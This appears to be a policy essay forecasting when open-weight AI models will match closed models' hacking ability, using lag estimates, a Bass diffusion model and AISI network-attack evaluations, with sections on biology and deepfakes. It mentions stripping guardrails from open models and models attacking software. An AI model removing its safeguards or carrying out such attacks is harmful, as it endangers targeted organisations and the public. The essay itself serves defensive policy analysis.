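The two sides are closest on controlling the companies that run models for others. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposes abandoning export controls that don't work, but argues that companies that provide access to models are often the best placed to deal with misuse. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, which is much more hostile to Chinese models, also predicts that an outright ban would fail. It proposes public testing first, then standards for cloud companies and possibly rules against hosting particular Chinese models, along with tighter limits on chips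 and distillation. It compares the hosting rules to the 2024 American ban on the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky.

Hardly anyone can run the largest models, such as Kimi K3, at home, so most people who use them depend on a hosting company. GLM-5.3's hosts did not intervene when Epoch AI used the model to attack Firefox, but a rule could require hosts to look for attacks, at least in countries that adopt it. But most uncensored models are far smaller than K3, and hosting rules have no effect on a model that someone runs on a laptop.

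## Forecasting the next dangerous capability

In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two closed OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. An open-weight model will probably match the older of the two, GPT-6 Astra, around the end of June 2027, though any date between February 2027 and June 2028 would be unsurprising. It is much harder to predict when somebody will do serious damage with such a model, because in the earlier cases measurable harm came anywhere from immediately to eight years after release.

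### Splitting the delay into parts

Four things usually happen between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its widespread misuse:

1. An open-weight model catches up with the closed one. For hacking, this has recently taken about 4 to 7 months.
2. Someone removes the open-weight model's guardrails. This can take minutes for a small model, and some models, such as Kimi K3, will attempt attacks without it.
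3. Someone makes the model easy to use, for example with a simple installer or a website that runs it.
4. Someone uses it to do harm.

A forecaster who adds up separate estimates of the four intervals will usually get a date that is too late, because some of the intervals overlap. People who build installers don't wait for people who remove guardrails. If the guardrails take three weeks to remove and the installer takes eight weeks to build, an easy-to-use uncensored model is ready eight weeks after release, not eleven. The fourth interval can also begin before the third ends, since a skilled criminal doesn't need an easy tool. Ease of use mainly affects how many people misuse a model, and has less effect on when the first of them does.

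The 6-to-12-month lag for models that fit on a gaming card already includes the first interval, so a forecaster should not add that interval either.

Only the first interval has to come before the others, because nobody can alter weights they don't have. But someone leaked Meta's LLaMA within about a week, and a spy or a criminal group could skip that interval entirely by stealing a closed model's weights.

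### How many people take it up

A release date does not tell a forecaster how many people will use a model. A common starting point is an equation that the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969 to predict sales of new consumer goods:

dN/dt = (p + qN/M)(M − N)

N is the number of people who have taken up the product by time t, and dN/dt is the rate at which new users arrive. M is the number who will ever take it up, so M − N is the number still to come. The constant p measures how readily people start on their own, perhaps after reading a news story, and q measures how readily they copy others. The equation multiplies q by N/M, the share of eventual users who have already started, so imitation is weak at first and then grows.

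Suppose that 10,000 people will eventually use a particular uncensored model, with illustrative values of p = 0.005 and q = 0.15 per month. After a year the model has about 1,490 users and is gaining about 233 a month. Of those new users, about 43 start on their own (0.005 × 8,510) and 190 copy someone else (0.15 × 0.149 × 8,510). Growth is fastest after about 22 months.

Now suppose that a one-step tool appears after a year and triples the number of people able to use the model, so that M rises to 30,000. Or suppose that a host bans the model, so fewer people come across it and p falls to 0.001. A stronger ban might also break up the forum where users recruit and help one another, which would halve q. The equation then gives these totals:

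| What changes | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,500 | 5,700 | 8,900 |
| One-step tool after a year | 1,500 | 10,100 | 23,300 |
| Ban after a year, lower p | 1,500 | 5,200 | 8,700 |
| Stronger ban after a year, lower p and q | 1,500 | 3,100 | 5,400 |
| Tool and stronger ban after a year | 1,500 | 3,900 | 8,400 |
| Ban on the first day, lower p | 300 | 1,900 | 6,000 |

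In this example, imposing the weaker ban after a year has little effect, because by then most new users are copying existing ones. It delays the 5,000th user by about a month, compared with about eleven months if the ban is imposed on the first day. When the tool and the stronger ban arrive together, the total number of users after three years is close to what it would have been with neither. But the tool raises the ceiling on that total, so it keeps climbing long after it would otherwise have levelled off.

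A tool raises M only if it removes the obstacle that was keeping people out. Heretic made guardrails easier to remove, but the difficulty of removing them was not what held back applications built on uncensored models, so tripling M for Heretic would have been a mistake. A forecaster should find out where people give up before deciding which input to change.

The equation counts everyone who has ever started, so N can never fall, even if most users leave. Early in the curve, very different values of M fit the data almost equally well. Forecasters also usually have only download counts to fit, and these become even less reliable after a ban. The equation is therefore better for comparing the effects of two policies than for predicting how many users there will be.

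### What the earlier cases can tell a forecaster

The earlier cases give a rough idea of how long the later intervals can take:

| Case | From method to easy tool | From release to measurable harm |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 25 years, from PGP to automatic encryption in WhatsApp | No comparable harm count |
| Printed guns | About 7 years, from the Liberator to a reliable hybrid | About 8 years from the Liberator, or 1 year from the hybrid |
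| Face-swap videos | 2 months, from the first forum to FakeApp | No delay, since the first videos already harmed the women in them |
| Uncensored language models | 1 to 2 years, from the 2024 research to Heretic | Not measured after more than three years |

Adapters for image models are not in the table because they serve much the same purpose as face-swap software. Counting them as a fifth case would make the evidence look broader than it is.

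Four cases are too few for a useful base rate, which is the frequency or typical value that a forecaster starts from before considering the details. The intervals in these cases already range from two months to 25 years. If the next technology were a random draw from the same pool as these four, there would still be a two in five chance that its interval fell outside that range, because each of the five would be equally likely to have the shortest or the longest. The four are also famous cases, which are not a random sample.

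The last entry in the table is also provisional. Uncensored chatbots may still cause measurable harm, as printed guns did after several years of causing little.

The cases are more useful for showing what caused the delays. Packaging a method that already worked took between two months and two years, while printed guns and easy encryption took much longer because they needed something new. A forecaster should therefore ask what work remains. If a capable open-weight model can already carry out an attack when an expert sets it up, the remaining work is mostly packaging, and a delay of months is more likely than years.

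### Why access widens while the leaders stay ahead

The price of building a model with a given ability falls quickly. For example, training a program to recognise objects in photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*).

"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" describes a model's performance as a function of the money spent on computing to train it. As chips and algorithms improve, the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls, so more people can afford it. The paper calls this the access effect. A given budget also buys better performance, which the paper calls the performance effect. The company with the largest budget therefore tends to discover a new capability first, and to have moved on to something better by the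 time a smaller company can afford it.

They cite figures showing that better algorithms halved the computing needed for image recognition about every nine months, while the computing a dollar could buy doubled about every two years. Together, these trends halve the cost about every six and a half months. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. If the same rates applied to language models, matching it four years later would cost about $600,000. This is only a rough guide, because language models may not progress at the same rate as image recognition, and a developer also needs skilled staff and good data.

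Most hobbyists never pay even the reduced price because, as Pilz and colleagues note, a developer that publishes its weights lets everyone else skip the cost of training. The access effect still matters to hobbyists because it increases the number of companies that can build a dangerous model and choose whether to publish it. As that number grows, an agreement not to publish becomes much harder to reach.

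Leading developers can use their better models for defence, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues identify two situations where this may fail. First, attack may be much easier than defence in some fields. A very good model for predicting proteins might not find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one. Second, performance may approach a ceiling, where further improvement hardly matters. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so today's leading developer has almost no advantage at that task. Near a ceiling, smaller developers catch up, and the defender can no longer rely on having the better model.

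### The time defenders have to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between when people can clearly see what attackers will soon be able to do and when that dangerous capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". Defenders can use this time to prepare. Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models.

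Toner objects that such a policy would have to restrict a fixed level of ability while the cost of reaching it kept falling. She compares this to a world in which nuclear bombs needed less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few large plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned enough soil. She expects such controls to become more intrusive and less effective. She accepts that controls on the largest computing clusters could still serve a different aim, influencing who builds the most advanced models.

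Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of a new capability, which Toner supports for limited periods, and researchers can lengthen it by identifying the capability earlier. Earlier identification gets less attention, but identifying a capability a month sooner gives defenders as much extra time as delaying its release by a month. GPT-6 Astra was on the market by September 2026, and AISI published its test of the model on 1 December. If an open-weight model matches Astra at the end of June 2027, defenders will have had seven months of public warning. A test published in September would have given them more than nine.

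In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make a related proposal to reduce the harm expected from a given spread of a given capability, partly because controls on development become less practical as more developers appear, and partly because such controls also block good uses. For hacking, Toner suggests training the operators of power grids and other essential services, putting the best closed models into defensive software, and planning how to recover from a large attack. She presents these as sketches and says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

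Her approach depends on the buffer being long enough. She concedes that it may not be, especially if several threats arrive together or essential services can't change their practices in time. A new technique could also suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. The buffer for that new ability would then be close to zero, and a forecast based on release dates would miss it.

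### Checking the method against Kimi K3

A forecaster can test this approach on a past event. In April 2026 Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos Preview became the first to complete The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated company networks. Kimi K3 completed it in July. The two results are comparable because AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and the later UK AISI / CAISI assessment describe the same 32-step attack, the same ten attempts per model and the same limit of 100 million tokens.

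| Model | Attempts completed | Average steps reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, closed, February 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, closed, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Kimi K3, open-weight, July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

In April, the best available figure for the lag in hacking would have been the 6 to 10 months that AISI had measured internally during 2025. A forecaster who added that lag to 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, would have predicted a date between October 2026 and February 2027. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, 3.6 months after the announcement. As a forecast of when an open-weight model would first complete the attack, the prediction was at least two months too late.

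If the question was when an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview, K3 had probably not done so. It reached about the same average step as Claude Opus 4.6, which was between five and six months old. But with only ten attempts, a result at least this lopsided in Mythos Preview's favour would occur about 29% of the time even if K3 and Mythos Preview were equally good. K3's single success is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

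GLM-5.3, which came out a month later and was much better at hacking, may have reached Mythos Preview's level on this network. If so, the lag was less than five months, still shorter than the forecast. By then Mythos Preview had also improved. AISI found that a newer version completed the attack in six of ten attempts.

The check suggests that lag figures from the previous year can be too long, and that the wording of the question can shift the answer by months. A single case can't show how often the method works. AISI's more recent estimate of 4 to 7 months would have given a better forecast, between August and November, but it wasn't published until July, so nobody could have used it in April.

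### When will an open-weight model match GPT-6 Astra?

Zero Energy, the network that the two OpenAI models solved, is harder than The Last Ones, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, taking a median of 42.6 hours and costing a median of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs, which typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

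Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the limits of the test. AISI switched off the models' hacking safeguards. Automated defences were running, but no security team was watching. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it didn't give them any login details. The result therefore doesn't show that either model could break into a well-defended company from outside.

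The first step in the forecast is to define what counts as a match. Requiring an open-weight model to succeed every time would be too strict, because a model that succeeds 90% of the time would succeed in all of 11 runs only about 31% of the time. A better rule is at least eight successes in ten completed runs. A model with a true success rate of 95% would almost always pass, while one at 50% would pass only about one time in eighteen.

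The forecast counts from September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was on the market. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the current lag in hacking at 6 to 7 months, so the first estimate is late March or April 2027.

Several things suggest a later date. AISI found a longer lag on simulated networks than on short tasks, and Zero Energy requires a model to work for many hours without getting stuck. The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded, to GPT-6 Astra, which always did, was also unusually large. OpenAI reports a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, the test built from 41 Chrome flaws, whereas K3 scored 32% in July. Adding about three months for these reasons moves the central estimate to the end of June. The three-month figure is a judgement, and another forecaster could reasonably add one month or six.

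The K3 case is a reason not to add more than that. Progress has also outrun expert forecasts several times. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI cut its estimate of how long it takes for the length of hacking tasks models can handle to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Newer models have since improved faster than that. AISI also expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for much longer than it did.

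These considerations lead to the following forecast for the first open-weight model to match GPT-6 Astra:

| Weights available by | Probability |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2027 | 20% |
| 30 June 2027 | 50% |
| 31 December 2027 | 80% |
| 30 June 2028 | 90% |

The range from February 2027 to June 2028 should contain the true date with about 80% probability. It extends much further after the central estimate than before it because many things could delay a matching model, but the model can't arrive much sooner than the shortest recorded lags would imply.

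### What would change the forecast

If an open-weight model completes The Last Ones in most of its attempts by February, that would be a good reason to move the central estimate a month or two earlier. A single success on Zero Energy would also be a good reason, since closed models went from occasional to frequent success on the easier network within months. If no open-weight model has achieved either by June, the estimate should move later.

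The leading open-weight developers are mostly Chinese, so a Chinese ban on publishing models that are good at hacking would matter more than any American rule. American open-weight models were about three months behind Chinese ones on general ability in December, so such a ban would at first move the central estimate to around September 2027. The estimate might move much further if American companies also became more cautious.

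Voluntary restraint by developers would probably have less effect. By early 2027, for example, Moonshot's rule of staying at least three months behind public closed models would no longer stop it from releasing a model that matches GPT-6 Astra.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend this kind of conditional forecast because officials need to know how a decision would change the outcome. They also advise governments to choose in advance which events will trigger a review of their plans. They are writing about the arrival of AI that can do most economically valuable work, but the advice applies just as well to a single capability. They say the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to show which forecasters are reliable.

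### How to score it

A forecast needs a date, a source and a rule for unclear cases. Here the date is the day anyone can download the weights, even if the test comes later. The source is a result AISI publishes by the end of 2028. Testers may remove the guardrails, since GPT-6 Astra also ran without its hacking safeguards. If AISI never tests a leading open-weight model on the network, the question should be void, because a lack of tests is not evidence that the models failed.

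AISI plans to change the network, which complicates judging the forecast. The next version will have two separate starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it. The forecast should use the second, because it is closer to the conditions that the setup error created. Passing only on an easier version would not count.

The Brier score is a common way to grade these forecasts. For each date, it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event has happened by then and 0 if it has not. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. If a matching model appeared in August 2027, the four probabilities in the forecast would score 0.04, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, an average of 0.085. If none had appeared by the middle of 2028, the average would be 0.435, much worse than always saying 50%. Because the four dates concern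 a single event, even a good score could be luck. Judging the method would take dozens of questions about different events.

The forecast also covers only a capability's availability, not the harm it might cause. Epoch AI notes that some sceptics played down Mythos Preview because GPT-5.5 did about as well on many hacking tests and its launch caused no catastrophe. That is a good reason not to treat a test result as a prediction of disaster. But GPT-5.5 is closed, so its launch is weak evidence about what would follow the release of an equally capable open-weight model.

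Forecasting harm requires separate questions, such as whether a court or government will attribute a major attack to an open-weight model by a given date. For example, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how a first major cyber, biological or chemical attack involving AI might happen.

### Biology

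An open-weight model may catch up in biology about as quickly as in hacking, unless its developer has filtered its training data thoroughly. But unlike hacking, biology then requires someone to do laboratory work, so the last interval could take years or never end. Test scores are therefore a poor basis for a forecast. A better question would be whether a new laboratory trial finds that beginners with an open-weight model complete significantly more tasks than beginners without one.

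Evidence is mixed on whether the buffer has already begun. Toner thought it had begun for models that help beginners create known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had said that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help. The later laboratory trial found no clear benefit for beginners, but it was too small to settle the question.

The Bass equation helps little with this threat, because one successful attacker could do more harm than thousands of curious users. The risk depends on whether any of the few people with both the intention and the skill can also get the materials. Pilz and colleagues therefore suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening DNA orders, which could still work after the knowledge has spread widely.

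Many biological defences also take longer to prepare than a software update. Toner's list includes stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. If a defence takes two years to build and open-weight models are six months behind closed ones, work has to start eighteen months before any closed model has the capability, so governments would have to act on a forecast, before anyone could demonstrate the danger.

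### Intimate deepfakes

For fake intimate pictures, the first three intervals are already over, since anyone with a web browser can use an open-weight image editor. There is no fourth interval, because the picture itself causes the harm. The capability already exists, so there is no point in forecasting when it will arrive.

The leaders' advantage doesn't help victims. Once a fake is good enough to humiliate someone, a better model adds little. Image editing is therefore close to the kind of performance ceiling that Pilz and colleagues describe.

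The useful forecasts are of how many users and victims there will be. The Bass equation fits better here because many ordinary people learn about these tools from one another. The example above suggests that, with so many users already, making the tools harder to discover would achieve less than breaking up the groups where people request and share the pictures. Forecasters could also test the effect of the EU's new ban by repeating AI Forensics' audit of popular image editors at the end of 2027, choosing the editors in the same way.
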